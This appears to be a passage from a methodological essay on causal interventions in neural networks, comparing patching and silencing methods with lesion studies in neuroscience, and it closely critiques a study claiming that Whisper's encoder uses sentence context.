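*AtP* (2024) identifies two common reasons why gradient-based estimates of patching effects miss important components. First, attention can be so strongly fixed on one position that a small change has almost no effect, even though a full patch would redirect it. The method addresses this by recalculating the attention exactly and using gradients only after that. Second, positive and negative effects can nearly cancel, which makes their sum unreliable. Randomly dropping some terms from the backward pass makes these cases easier to find.

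*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) instead calculates a reliability score for each estimate and corrects the doubtful ones using curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. This should help where the response bends smoothly, but not for the toy unit at 0.5, where the slope and curvature are both zero.

Peng and Nuchged used gradient estimates as a first step in the prosody study. From dictionaries of roughly 25,000 to 33,000 features, they selected between 33 and 102 for each model and contrast, then tested these by changing them. This catches features that the estimate wrongly includes, but not features it misses. For those, *AtP* recommends patching random groups of the components with low estimates, which puts a statistical limit on how large any missed effect is likely to be.

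Gradients do not solve the problem of combinations, because the estimated effect of patching several units in one layer is the sum of their separate estimates. Suppose a later unit multiplies two earlier ones, both of which are 0 for "beach" and 1 for "peach". Patching both into the "beach" run raises the product from 0 to 1. But in the original "beach" run, the slope for each unit is 0 because the other unit is 0, so the estimate for the pair is also 0.

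## Deciding what an intervention effect shows about location

Suppose a researcher silences some units in block 12 of Whisper's encoder, and the model begins to transcribe "peach" as "beach". Block 12 may distinguish /p/ from /b/, but silencing may also have damaged the network in general, or the silenced units may only have carried a result that earlier units computed. If the transcript stays the same, block 12 may still distinguish the two sounds, because other units may do the same job or later layers may make up for the loss.

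### When silencing a unit changes nothing

OR and AND gates complicate silencing as well as patching. For example, two units may both be on for "peach", and a later output may require only one of them in one network but both in another.

| Units silenced | Output if either unit is enough | Output if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| First | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

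Silencing the units one at a time is misleading in both networks. In the first, neither unit seems to matter. In the second, each seems to account for the whole output, so the two effects add up to 200% of it. The effect of silencing a unit therefore does not measure the share of a function that the unit performs.

The control of eye movements is an example of the first case in the brain. *Methods matter*, a guide to lesion techniques, describes how the frontal eye field in the cortex and the superior colliculus in the midbrain both connect directly to the brainstem circuits for rapid eye movements. Stimulating either area makes the eyes move. Animals that permanently lose one area have only temporary difficulty with these movements, while animals that lose both have lasting difficulty. An experimenter who removed only the colliculus and waited before testing might have concluded that it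 had no part in moving the eyes.

Silencing two units in a network takes no more effort than silencing one, so a researcher can test for redundancy between any units they suspect. They cannot test every combination, however, and a null result for one unit is weak evidence about its role until someone has silenced it together with its likely substitutes. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, note that researchers can switch off many attention heads in language models with little visible effect, and describe these heads as apparently "redundant or superfluous". Researchers can distinguish the two by silencing more and more of the heads together, because the model will fail at some point if the heads are redundant but will still work with all of them silenced if they are superfluous.

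### Compensation within a run and over weeks

Silencing a component can have no effect on later steps even if no other component duplicates it, because many networks rescale their activations before each step. Suppose a frame's activations are 6 and 8, and the network divides them by their overall length, √(6² + 8²) = 10, to get 0.6 and 0.8. If one component supplied 3 of the 6 and 4 of the 8, silencing it leaves activations of 3 and 4. Their length is 5, so rescaling again gives 0.6 and 0.8, and later steps receive the same values even though the component supplied half of each activation.

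Compensation can also involve units that change their behaviour, like the backup heads in GPT-2 small. With full access, a researcher can test for both kinds directly by silencing the component twice, once letting the later layers respond and once holding their responses at the values from the intact run. In the rescaling example, the second run still divides by 10, which gives 0.3 and 0.4, so the loss becomes visible. The difference between the two runs measures the compensation. The second run combines activations that would never occur together naturally, so it is better for detecting compensation than for measuring a unit's importance in normal use.

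A frozen network can compensate only within a run, but a brain can also reorganise over weeks. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted many of the inhibitory neurons in an area that helps to control song in adult songbirds. The birds sang badly for 30 to 90 days, then recovered a song very similar to the original. But neurons there still fired less than normal when the birds were in the dark, and one of the area's rhythms was still abnormally strong. The recovered song therefore doesn't show that the muted neurons were unnecessary, because the birds may have learned to produce it differently.

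### When sudden silencing disrupts too much

A deficit right after silencing can be as misleading as a later recovery. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues temporarily silenced the motor cortex of rats that had learned a precise movement, and an area called Nif in songbirds (*Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, 2015). The movements and songs deteriorated severely. After permanent lesions of the same areas, however, both skills recovered without treatment.

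*Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* gives two possible explanations for recovery. Either the area was never directly involved, or another area took over. Evidence from the songbirds supports the first. Silencing one area disturbed activity in a downstream area, and the song returned once the downstream area had adjusted. The silenced area seems to have had a permissive role, keeping the downstream area in working order, rather than an instructive role, supplying the pattern of the song.

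*What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, a review of work on auditory cortex, reports that deficits are often worst soon after inactivation and continue to change for a long time, so the timing of a test affects its result. Inactivation can also exaggerate a deficit if it spreads beyond the target, or hide one if it spares part of the target. *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* (Reardon, 2015) reports that Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of optogenetics, was not surprised that temporary and permanent methods give different results. He said that any manipulation may reveal only part of the picture.

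These results also support the caution of Hect and colleagues, who concluded only that their patient's voice perception depended on the circuit as a whole, not on primary auditory cortex in particular.

Networks can have permissive units as well. Suppose a later unit computes max(0, A + B − 5), where A is evidence for a word and varies from 0 to 4, while B is 5 for every sound. The output then equals A. Setting B to zero makes the output zero for every sound, even though B carries no information about the sounds. Replacing B with its average leaves the output unchanged. In this example, comparing the two replacement values therefore distinguishes a permissive unit from an instructive one. A researcher who used only zero could not wait for the network to recover, because a frozen network never readjusts.

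Interventions on a network avoid the problems of spreading current and spared tissue. They still change later layers, but the researcher can record all of these changes.

### Matched control sets

Removing any hundred units may harm speech recognition a little. To test whether a particular hundred matter more, the researcher compares them with matched control sets, which have the same number of units from the same layers, with similar activity, but are chosen without regard to the property under study. If the target set has a larger effect than all of 20 control sets, its rank gives a p-value of 1/21, or about 0.05. With 999 control sets, the p-value can be as low as 0.001. That many controls are easy to run in a network, whereas Hect and colleagues had a single control site in one patient.

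Ma, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *From Semantics to Readout*, used a control of this kind to study how an audio-language model reports when a sound occurs. They trained Qwen2.5-Omni further on questions such as when a dog barks in a clip of about ten seconds. They scored each answer by its overlap with the correct interval, which is the time the two share divided by the total time they cover. Training changed only the language-model part, not the audio encoder, and raised the average overlap from 0.37 to 0.68.

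Each layer of the language model adds an update to the activations at every audio position. For 100 questions, Ma and colleagues removed one layer's updates at the positions within the interval the model had given as its answer. In layer 16, this lowered the overlap by more than 0.05 for 39% of the questions, compared with 13% when they removed the same number of updates at random positions.

This control is useful but not strict. For 44 of the 100 questions, the clip had too few positions outside the interval, so the random set could include target positions. For 17 of those, the interval covered the whole clip and the two sets were identical. These cases shrink the difference, which was 37.5 percentage points for the other 56 questions and 26 for all 100. Selection could instead inflate the difference, because layer 16 had the largest of all 28 layers and the confidence interval of 15 to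 36 points does not correct for choosing the largest.

The sets were also matched for number but not for activity, since positions inside the interval usually contain a sound and random positions may contain silence. A stricter control would remove updates at positions that contain a different sound from the same clip. The random control also does not explain why removing the updates at all audio positions harmed fewer answers (32%) than removing only those inside the interval (39%). The gap is only seven questions and may be chance. If it is real, part of the harm comes from the mismatch between altered and unaltered positions rather than from lost information.

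### Control tasks and double dissociation

Comparisons between matched sets are hard to interpret when many units share the information. If intervening on the target set and intervening on each control set all reduce word recognition by ten points, the interventions may be causing general damage, or every set may carry some information about words. An unrelated control task helps to separate these explanations. If the same interventions leave recognition of musical instruments intact, general damage is less likely.

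However, a difference between two tasks can also arise because one of them is more fragile. Here is an invented example.

| Units silenced | Words correct | Instruments correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| Set A | 60% | 88% |
| Set B | 89% | 65% |

The result for set A could simply mean that recognising words requires finer detail, so any damage affects word recognition first. The result for set B makes this unlikely, because damaging set B impairs instrument recognition and spares word recognition. Neuroscientists call this crossed pattern a double dissociation. In a network, the researcher can also measure the fragility of each task directly, by adding increasing amounts of noise to random units and recording accuracy on both tasks.

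The control task may also show that a set of units is mislabelled, as when Kim and colleagues found that silencing their music-selective units impaired the detection of other sounds. But even a double dissociation can have a trivial cause, such as the shift towards certain answers that complicated the emotion study, if one set of units makes the answer "angry" more likely and the other makes "happy" more likely. As with the models used to detect cognitive impairment, researchers can check for this by testing whether the scores still rank the clips correctly.

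### Stimulating and removing primary auditory cortex

Hamilton and colleagues found a double dissociation using electrical stimulation. Current in primary auditory cortex made patients hear imaginary sounds but didn't impair their speech perception, while current in the superior temporal gyrus impaired speech perception without producing imaginary sounds. The imaginary sounds show that the current in primary auditory cortex reached working auditory tissue. Without them, the patients' normal speech perception could have meant that the current was too weak.

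Hamilton and colleagues also describe a case in which surgical removal of primary auditory cortex left speech perception unaffected. Stimulation and removal partly make up for each other's weaknesses, because stimulation leaves the brain no time to reorganise and the effect of removal doesn't depend on where a current spreads. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that primary auditory cortex is neither necessary nor sufficient for perceiving speech.

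Redundancy remains a problem for the first half of that conclusion. Each hemisphere has a primary auditory cortex, so one may be able to replace the other. Hamilton and colleagues also argue that the superior temporal gyrus has its own parallel input. Speech perception could then survive the loss of primary cortex even if primary cortex normally contributes to it, as in the case where either unit is enough. The decisive test, blocking each route separately and then both together, would take three runs in a network but could not be done surgically in a patient.

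The recordings provide some evidence that the superior temporal gyrus doesn't just pass on what primary cortex has computed. A site's responses to pure tones were a good guide to its frequency tuning for speech in primary cortex, but not in the superior temporal gyrus. The patch of the gyrus that responded as early as primary cortex also responded to tones, but usually to several separate frequencies, whereas primary sites typically had one clear peak, so the patch doesn't look like a copy of primary cortex. However, the evidence for this patch comes from only 15 electrodes, so a small delay between it and primary cortex could have gone unnoticed.

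### Computing a property or passing it on

Cutting both auditory nerves would abolish speech perception, even though the nerves don't recognise words. A control task would show that the effect isn't specific to speech, because the person could no longer hear music either. But a control task wouldn't expose a pathway that carried only speech and did no analysis of its own, because cutting it would leave music perception intact. Such a pathway would also pass a test with matched control sets and could produce a double dissociation.

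Following information through the layers can help. In a second experiment, Ma and colleagues used 100 pairs of questions that asked about different events in the same clip. The model answered the second question, but with one activation replaced by its value from the run with the first. They patched either the words that name the event, using an average over those words, or the last position before the answer. They scored each layer by where the new answer fell:

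S = overlap with the first event's interval − overlap with the second event's interval

They calculated a similar score for the start time alone. Patching the event's name in early-to-middle layers moved the start time towards the first event, but this effect ended around the middle of the network. Patching the last position had the same effect only in the final layers. It affected the start time more than it affected the whole interval, probably because the model writes the end time after the start time.

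Late patches of the event's name give negative scores, which Ma and colleagues describe as a bias towards the second event. But a patch with no effect would also give a negative score, because the model would still answer the second question. The simpler reading is that the model has already copied the name's information elsewhere by the middle layers, so changing the original comes too late. Between the middle and final layers, neither patch works well. The information may be at positions the study didn't patch, or at several positions at once, so that changing one copy is not enough.

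The model analyses the sound in neither place. Both runs contain the same audio, so the patches can transfer only which event the question is about and, near the end, the answer the model is about to give. A researcher who patched only the last position might have concluded that the model processes timing in the final layers, but those layers may only be where the answer becomes available for output.

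In a third experiment, Ma and colleagues tested whether the additional training had changed the activations at the audio positions or the way later layers use them. They inserted activations from the model before or after training into a prompt for identifying the sound, let the later layers of either model complete the answer, and measured how close the answer was in meaning to the name of the event. For activations from layers 11 to 18, switching to the trained model's later layers raised the score by 0.050, while switching to its activations lowered it by 0.006. The difference was larger for activations from early layers (0.093 against −0.002), but that comparison is less fair because most of the network comes after the insertion.

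Training thus seems to have changed mainly how the later layers read the audio positions. In the first experiment, removing updates at those positions made the answers worse, which shows that the trained model uses them but not that its new skill is stored there.

### Patching weights instead of activations

*Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for separating the source of a capability from the places that use it. The method requires two models with the same architecture, one of which has had further training. In a simple example, one unit multiplies its input by w₁, and a second multiplies the result by w₂. Before the further training, w₁ is 0 and w₂ is 1. Afterwards, both are 1. For an input of 3, the output is therefore 0 before the further training and 3 after.

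| What the original model receives from the trained one | Output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| First unit's activation | 3 |
| Second unit's activation | 3 |
| First unit's weight | 3 |
| Second unit's weight | 0 |

Patching activations gives both units full credit, because the second unit's activation already contains the first one's work. Patching weights gives credit only to the first unit, the one that training changed. For a component c, Sun and colleagues calculate the recovered fraction:

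E(c) = [F(original with c's trained weights) − F(original)] / [F(trained) − F(original)]

F measures how far a model's internal state points in a direction associated with following a given instruction, such as writing only in capital letters. The study covered language models that had learned to follow instructions, mainly a small version of Llama.

For the capital-letters instruction, activation patching pointed mostly to attention heads in the middle layers, whereas weight patching pointed to units in early layers. Silencing a few of the heads severely impaired performance, but giving those heads to the original model restored little of that performance. Giving it the early units restored much more. The heads therefore seem to gather and pass on a signal that begins in the early units. Sun and colleagues also traced the inputs of the 20 top-ranked heads. Weight patching had selected about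 half of the units they found for this instruction, and about a third on average across six instructions.

Silencing a fairly small set of the early units made performance collapse, although no single unit accounted for the collapse. Weight patching can also miss units that matter only in combination. If training had raised both w₁ and w₂ from 0 to 1 in the simple example, transferring either weight alone would restore nothing, so the method would miss both units.

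Researchers could apply the method to an audio model and a further-trained copy, such as the two versions in the sound-timing study, to find where training stored a difference between them. The network may first compute the property from a sound elsewhere, since an early unit may supply a necessary acoustic feature that is the same in both versions.

With full access, a researcher can trace a property through every position and layer and test which steps depend on which. This doesn't determine where the property counts as computed, because each layer may make it only slightly easier to decode. The first layer where decoding succeeds then depends on the choice of readout and threshold.

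### A processor with every transistor recorded

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested the methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers already understood, a simulated processor from an early Atari games console. They could record all 3,510 transistors, rerun the same game exactly and remove any transistor they liked.

They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games. Some of these removals stopped only one game, so a researcher might have called one of those transistors a "Donkey Kong transistor".

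That label would be wrong, because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two numbers, that any game might use. The other games served as control tasks, but they didn't prevent the mistake, because each game combines many operations and a difference between games doesn't isolate any of them. A double dissociation, in which two transistors each stopped a different game, would have the same problem. The 1,565 transistors without an effect are also hard to interpret, because the simulation covered only the start of each game.

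Complete recordings were no more informative. The activity of some transistors depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. Jonas and Kording suggest that these transistors' activity probably differed between stages of the game. They conclude that current methods may not lead to understanding even with more data, and doubt that locating a function amounts to understanding it.

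"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" says that its lesions might have been more meaningful if it had been possible to isolate a single function, for example by making the processor repeat one arithmetic operation. A circuit that adds two binary digits shows how this could work. It outputs a carry digit followed by a sum digit, so 1 + 0 gives 01 (binary for 1) and 1 + 1 gives 10 (binary for 2). If a researcher thinks that a certain wire holds the carry, they can predict that patching its value from the 1 + 1 run into the 1 + 0 run will give 11, or binary for 3. They could not predict this from the label "Donkey Kong wire". General damage would be unlikely to produce this specific wrong answer every time.

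Millière and Buckner defend interventions of this kind, which test a definite hypothesis about what a component does. They argue that an activation pattern is a representation only if it carries the information, the system uses that information, and the system can get it wrong. Decoding addresses only the first condition. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, likewise ask researchers to state hypotheses that an experiment could refute, and warn against assuming that a single unit is responsible for a clearly defined part of a network's behaviour.

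Another reply is that a processor is a poor stand-in for a brain or a trained network. *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by a neuroscientist, argues that engineers deliberately design transistors and games independently, so a transistor's activity has little to do with what happens in the game. In a brain or a trained network, learning adjusts the small parts according to how well the whole performs. The essay points out that researchers have found many units with recognisable meanings in trained networks, and can predictably change a network's behaviour by altering them. This plausibly explains why the methods work better in trained networks, but the essay doesn't test the explanation.

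Jonas and Kording recommend testing methods on artificial systems whose workings are known. In GPT-2 small, backup heads were much easier to find by silencing heads together than one at a time, which is some evidence that richer interventions do better in such tests. For audio, a researcher could build a small network with a phoneme detector at a known place, a duplicate of it elsewhere and a later unit that only copies the detector's output. A method that can't tell these three apart in the small network is unlikely to do so in Whisper.

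## A published study examined step by step: context in a speech recogniser's encoder

If a speaker says "white lice" in a sentence about dinner, Whisper may write "white rice". The usual explanation is that the mistake arises in the decoder, which works partly as a language model, while the encoder analyses the sound. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) argue that the encoder also encodes which words are likely in context, and that this information can override the sound. If they are right, the encoder's activations for "lice" depend on the rest of the sentence, and a researcher who treats the encoder as purely acoustic will miss the word knowledge it contains.

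The study used interventions, readouts and a way of turning activations from intermediate encoder layers into text. Glazer and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version in the proceedings of the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in March 2026. It has the same patching results as the earlier version and adds no controls.

### Lice, rice and white noise

Glazer and colleagues used a text-to-speech program to make 700 spoken sentences, each containing a word that sounds like a more expected one. Whisper large-v3 wrote the expected word and got every other word right in 153 of them. Qwen2-Audio, which connects a Whisper encoder to a larger language model, did the same in 251.

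They then patched white-noise activations into each model's runs of the sentences it had misheard. The patched activation is a mixture:

ã = (1 − α) a + α a′

Here a is the component's original activation, a′ is its activation for white noise, and α sets the amount of noise. An α of 1 replaces the original completely. The paper doesn't report the value of α used for its results.

| | Whisper | Qwen2-Audio |
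|---|---|---|
| Contextual errors | 153 | 251 |
| Spoken word restored | 136 (88.9%) | 176 (70.1%) |
| Restored through the encoder | 130 (85.0%) | 171 (68.1%) |
| Restored through the decoder | 126 (82.4%) | 147 (58.6%) |

Surprisingly, noise in the encoder restored the spoken word to the transcript, though noise would normally make a transcript worse. Glazer and colleagues conclude that the noise disrupted a contextual expectation inside the encoder, and they call this direct evidence that semantic influence originates there.

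However, the test hardly distinguishes the encoder from the decoder, because for most sentences it places the error in both. If the 136 are the sentences that at least one route restored, 120 of them (130 + 126 − 136) responded to both routes, 10 only to the encoder and 6 only to the decoder.

### How many chances each sentence had

The paper doesn't define "restored" or say how many components the researchers tried for each sentence. The encoder's 32 blocks each have an attention part and a feed-forward part, which makes 64 components. Testing single attention heads would add another 640. If a sentence counted as restored when any one patch worked, 85% may be unremarkable. With 64 independent patches that each had a 3% chance of bringing back the spoken word, the expected share of restored sentences would be:

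1 − 0.97⁶⁴ ≈ 0.86

The effects of real patches overlap, so the true share would be lower for the same 3%. A single component restoring 85% of the sentences would be a striking result, but the published numbers fit either case.

The patches produced the right word, which is limited evidence against general damage, since damage would usually produce many different wrong words. The evidence is limited because Glazer and colleagues designed the sentences so that two words compete, and the spoken word is probably the model's second choice in most errors. If "rice" is only slightly ahead of "lice", many disturbances could reverse the order. The analysis also covers only sentences the model got wrong, so it could not detect patches that turn a correct "lice" into "rice".

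The paper reports no replacement value other than white noise for this experiment, and no matched control set.

### Damaging the context instead of the expectation

Even a reliable effect from one encoder component could come from the decoder's use of context. In "the chef served the curry with white lice", the decoder gets "chef" and "curry" from the encoder. If noise blurs those words, the decoder is less likely to choose "rice", so the transcript could return to the spoken "lice" even if the encoder itself did not predict words from context. Errors in the rest of the transcript would be a sign of this, but the paper doesn't report how accurate the other words were after patching.

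Comparing the two models shows that the decoder strongly affects contextual errors. Glazer and colleagues describe Qwen2-Audio's encoder as a frozen copy of Whisper's. If so, both decoders received the same activations for every sentence, yet Qwen2-Audio made a contextual error on at least 98 sentences where Whisper did not. The difference on those sentences must come from the decoders, though the encoder may still have contributed to the bias.

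There is independent evidence that a speech encoder can use context. *Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models* (2024) tested wav2vec 2.0 with sounds between /l/ and /r/. English words can begin with "tr" but not "tl", and with "sl" but hardly ever "sr". The model's response to the same ambiguous sound shifted towards /r/ after a /t/ and towards /l/ after an /s/, as people's perception does. This effect emerged around the fourth transformer layer, and the model has no separate decoder that could have supplied it.

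*Perception of Phonological Assimilation by Neural Speech Recognition Models* (2024) examined how wav2vec 2.0 handles consonants that change to resemble their neighbours. Neighbouring sounds, a much more local kind of context than the topic of a sentence, affected how often the model recovered the original consonant. The meaning of the sentence did not, although it does affect human listeners. *Perceptual compensation for tonal context in self-supervised speech models* (2026), a study of Mandarin tones, suggests that a model may need supervised training to use some kinds of context. Whisper learned from transcripts, so the negative results for wav2vec 2.0 may not apply to it.

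*The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) reports an effect of phrase predictability in Whisper's encoder, even after accounting for the phrase's duration. However, people tend to pronounce predictable phrases less carefully, and duration captures only part of that difference.

### Reading categories from single words

As further support, Glazer and colleagues trained linear readouts to distinguish pairs of word categories, such as fruits and clothing, from encoder activations averaged over time. Accuracy averaged 85.6% in the last layer, compared with 50% for guessing. The words weren't in sentences, so this result can't show that context changes how the encoder represents a word. It is relevant only to the broader claim that the encoder carries meaning.

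The paper reports some details of the experiment inconsistently. The main text gives 66 pairs of categories, but the appendix lists 11 categories, which allow only 55 pairs, and describes results for 47. The appendix also gives the activations 768 dimensions, although the large encoder has 1,280 units per frame. According to *Analyzing Speech Condition Effects in Dysarthric ASR* (2026), 768 is the width of Whisper-small. That model has only 12 blocks, and the appendix reports layers 22 to 31, so 768 is probably an error.

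More importantly, the paper mentions "held-out test sets" but doesn't say how the words were divided, so the test words may not have been new to the readout. One clue is that the best pairs of categories scored 93.3%, 96.7% and 100%, which would be 28, 29 and 30 correct out of 30. Each category has 50 words, so a test set of 30 would be 30% of the 100 words in a pair, with one recording of each. In that case the test words were new, but a single mistake changed a pair's accuracy by 3.3 points.

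New words can still share sounds with the training words. Many names of countries end in "-ia" or "-land", and many professions in "-er" or "-ist", so a readout could learn the endings. Of the five categories listed in the appendix, countries have the highest average accuracy (91.2%), followed by professions (84.2%). But accuracy is only 73.0% for academic subjects, many of which end in "-ology" or "-ics", so endings are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

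The rise in accuracy with depth isn't specific to meaning, since it also occurs for properties a listener can judge from the sound without understanding a word. In the same encoder, accuracy for the speaker's gender rose from 55.5% in the lowest layer to 94.6% in layer 25. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) found that accuracy for speaking style rose from about 51% to 83% across the encoder of Whisper large-v2.

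Choi, Pasad and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Speech Representations are More Phonetic than Semantic*, separated sound from meaning more directly. In six models trained without transcripts, they compared pairs of words that sound alike, such as "dog" and "dig", with pairs that have similar meanings, such as "dog" and "puppy". Sound-alikes had more similar activations than synonyms in every layer, although synonyms had more similar activations than random pairs. They did not test Whisper, whose training might produce a different result.

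The best evidence that Whisper's encoder represents meaning comes from Shim, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2025), in *Languages in Whisper-Style Speech Encoders Align Both Phonetically and Semantically*. They tested whether the activations for a spoken sentence could identify its translation among recordings in another language. They paired distant languages, such as English and Chinese, and removed sentences with names, loanwords and other words that sound alike in both. Retrieval stayed well above chance in the last layers. Of two similar open models, the one also trained to translate did better, especially in its final layers. Similar sounds can't easily explain these results, but the study doesn't test whether sentence meaning changes the encoding of an ambiguous word.

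### Middle layers in a decoder trained on the last

Glazer and colleagues also used a method they call the encoder lens, which skips the upper layers of the encoder. The program takes the activations of layer i, hᵢ, applies the rescaling step that normally follows the last layer, and gives the result to the decoder:

text from layer i = Dec(norm(hᵢ))

Whisper's layers 0 to 22 gave mostly empty transcripts. From layer 20 to layer 27, the decoder sometimes produced a fluent sentence that began like the recording and then departed from it. For a recording that begins "Yes, I need repose", layer 26 gave "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom." Repetition loops began at layer 27, were most common around layer 30 and affected about 60% of the samples. Only the last two layers gave correct transcripts. Glazer and colleagues suggest that Whisper may behave like a language model loosely connected to the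 sound in these middle layers.

However, the decoder was trained to use only the final layer's output. A middle layer may contain the right words in a form the decoder can't use, and the decoder may then complete the sentence from what it learned about text. *DecoderLens* (Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2023) had applied the same method to smaller versions of Whisper and listed this mismatch as a limitation. It also tested the method on a small network trained to solve logic problems. That network's decoder wrote answers in the correct format even when it received random noise, so well-formed output is weak evidence of what the encoder has computed.

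Differences between models also point to a mismatch. In Langedijk and colleagues' example from Whisper-medium, which has 24 encoder layers, layer 15 already produced the whole sentence correctly except for "not news" instead of "not in use". Layer 21 corrected this, either by using context or by analysing the sound more finely. The large model usually needed 31 of its 32 layers, though there is no obvious reason why a larger model would recognise words so much later.

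Glazer and colleagues report that Qwen2-Audio's decoder gave accurate transcripts from the last five encoder layers, including layers from which Whisper's decoder produced loops. If the two encoders are the same, those layers contained the words, but Whisper's decoder could not extract them. From earlier layers, Qwen2-Audio often output "Kids are talking by the door", a phrase that appeared at least once for 390 of the 400 recordings. Glazer and colleagues attribute it to memorised training data.

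Skipping layers also gives some support to the encoder claim. Shim and colleagues tried it on seven languages that Whisper doesn't officially support. For Javanese, transcripts from the final layer contained many Indonesian words, while those from layer 29 had spellings closer to the sound, and the character error rate fell from 41.3% to 36.1%. The last few encoder layers may therefore pull unfamiliar speech towards familiar words. But the error rate didn't improve for two of the seven languages, and it improved by less than two points for two others. The remaining two, Kyrgyz and Irish, improved more but still had error rates of about 80% or higher.

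### Two places that stop a loop

The paper's most precise localisation is in the decoder. Whisper sometimes repeats a phrase hundreds of times, and Glazer and colleagues collected 102 recordings that tended to cause this. They replaced the activations of one decoder component at a time, either with zeros or with values from a clean recording.

Patching cross-attention, through which the decoder takes in the encoder's output, stopped many of the loops. Patching layer 23 resolved 76% of cases, and patching layer 18 resolved another 13%. Within layer 18, head 13 alone reduced repetition by 78.1%. Changing the feed-forward parts or self-attention, which draws on the text already written, had no measurable effect. The paper concludes that the failure is highly localised.

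It is unclear what the 78.1% measures. It can't be a share of 102 recordings, because 79 of them would be 77.5% and 80 would be 78.4%. It may refer to a subset, or to an average reduction in repetition. If it is comparable with the other figures, and the two sites together fix 89% of cases, then either site alone fixes about 65% of cases (76 + 78.1 − 89).

A loop would behave this way if it depended on both sites, or if almost any disturbance of cross-attention could break it. In either case, no single place produces the repetition. Head 13 also appears to be the best of 640 cross-attention heads, measured on the same recordings the researchers used to find it. The null result for self-attention is weak too, because each test left 31 other self-attention layers intact.

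*Calm-Whisper* (2025) shows why the effect of masking one head should be compared with the effect of masking others. It masked each of 20 self-attention heads in the decoder and measured how often Whisper transcribed non-speech sounds as words. Masking reduced this error for eight heads and increased it for the other 12. Changes elsewhere in the model can also reduce this kind of error. Aparin and colleagues cut false speech detections by 70% by adjusting features of their learned dictionaries.

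Work on other recognisers suggests that repetition loops depend on both the decoder and its input. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) masked 30% of the audio and counted the insertions in the transcripts. Loops made up 86% of the insertions for Whisper-small and 35% for Whisper large-v3, compared with 3% for a recogniser with a Qwen3 language model as its decoder and under 2% for wav2vec 2.0 without a language model. But loops were common in Granite, which also uses a language model and compresses the audio heavily before decoding.

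### Runs that would decide

The most direct test of the encoder claim would use one recording of "lice" in two sentences, one about dinner and one about a school nurse, with the word at the same frames in both. After the encoder had processed both sentences, the researcher would swap only that word's frames between them and give the decoder the same earlier text as before. The output measure would be the score for "lice" minus the score for "rice".

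Suppose this measure is −2 for the dinner sentence and 3 for the nurse sentence. If it stays at −2 after the target frames from the nurse sentence replace those in the dinner sentence, the bias comes from the decoder or from the frames of other words. If it rises to 2, most of the bias was in the target word's frames. The recording of the word is identical in both sentences, so no acoustic reference model restricted to that word could explain the rise.

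A rise would require one more check, because the decoder might be using traces of earlier words in those frames. The researcher can repeat the exchange only along the direction that separates /l/ from /r/ in words spoken alone. If this produces most of the rise, context has changed how the encoder represents the consonant.

Another run would prevent context from reaching the word's frames inside the encoder. The researcher would have to block all attention between the target word and the rest of the sentence in every layer, then do the same for another word as a control. *BrainWhisperer* (2026), which uses a modified Whisper encoder to decode speech from brain activity, restricts attention in the lower layers to a window of nearby frames. This restriction wouldn't be enough here, because information can travel further with each layer. With a window of 10 frames (0.2 seconds) on each side,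 it could travel 320 frames, or 6.4 seconds, through 32 layers. If the contextual errors persist when the target word is cut off, the decoder can produce them without contextual information in the word's frames. If they disappear only when the target word is cut off, and the other words remain correct, the errors require the encoder to mix in context.

The other doubts need simpler runs.

| Doubt | Run | Result for the published claim | Result against it |
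|---|---|---|---|
| Each sentence had many chances | Choose one encoder component on half of the 153 sentences and test it on the rest, next to every other component | It restores far more words than almost all the others | It restores only a few, or most components do as well |
| Any disturbance can tip a close contest | Apply the same patch where Whisper correctly wrote "lice", and where the speaker really said "rice" | Both words stay correct | Correct words change about as often as wrong ones did |
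| White noise has unusual effects | Repeat the patch with the mean, the best constant and values from a neutral sentence | The spoken word returns with all of them | It returns only with white noise |
| Sound stands in for meaning | Test the category readout on new sound-alikes such as "pear" and "bear", next to a readout of phoneme counts | The encoder readout is clearly better | The two are equally accurate |
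| The decoder can't read middle layers | Fit a linear map from each middle layer to the last on other recordings, then decode | Fluent but wrong sentences remain | Correct transcripts appear |
| Many changes can stop a loop | Compare both sites with random cross-attention heads on new recordings, and patch looping activations into clean runs | Only these sites stop loops, and they can also start them | Random heads stop loops as often, or neither site can start one |

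The first three rows and the exchange of frames matter most for the claim about context. They require only a few hundred sentences and no retraining of Whisper.

### What a human listener cannot undergo

An experimenter can run the behavioural half of the sentence test on people by putting one recording of "lice" into two sentences and asking listeners what they heard, and can also record their brain activity. *On the Use/Misuse of the Term 'Phoneme'* (2019) describes a related experiment. Richard Warren replaced a short piece of speech with another sound, such as a cough, and listeners did not notice that anything was missing. In both cases the experimenter changes the sound and has to infer which stage of processing filled in the rest.

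The exchange of frames has no human equivalent, because it would require recording the complete state of a person's auditory cortex during one word and imposing it on the same cortex during another sentence. Cooling or electrical stimulation can disturb a region, but neither can keep context from affecting the response to one word while leaving that context available to later areas. A human version of the encoder lens would require a direct connection from an early auditory area to the areas that produce an answer, and a human version of the comparison with Qwen2-Audio would require two people to share an auditory cortex.

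Even the simpler controls would be difficult because they depend on repetition, and a person who has noticed the lice once will expect them the next time.
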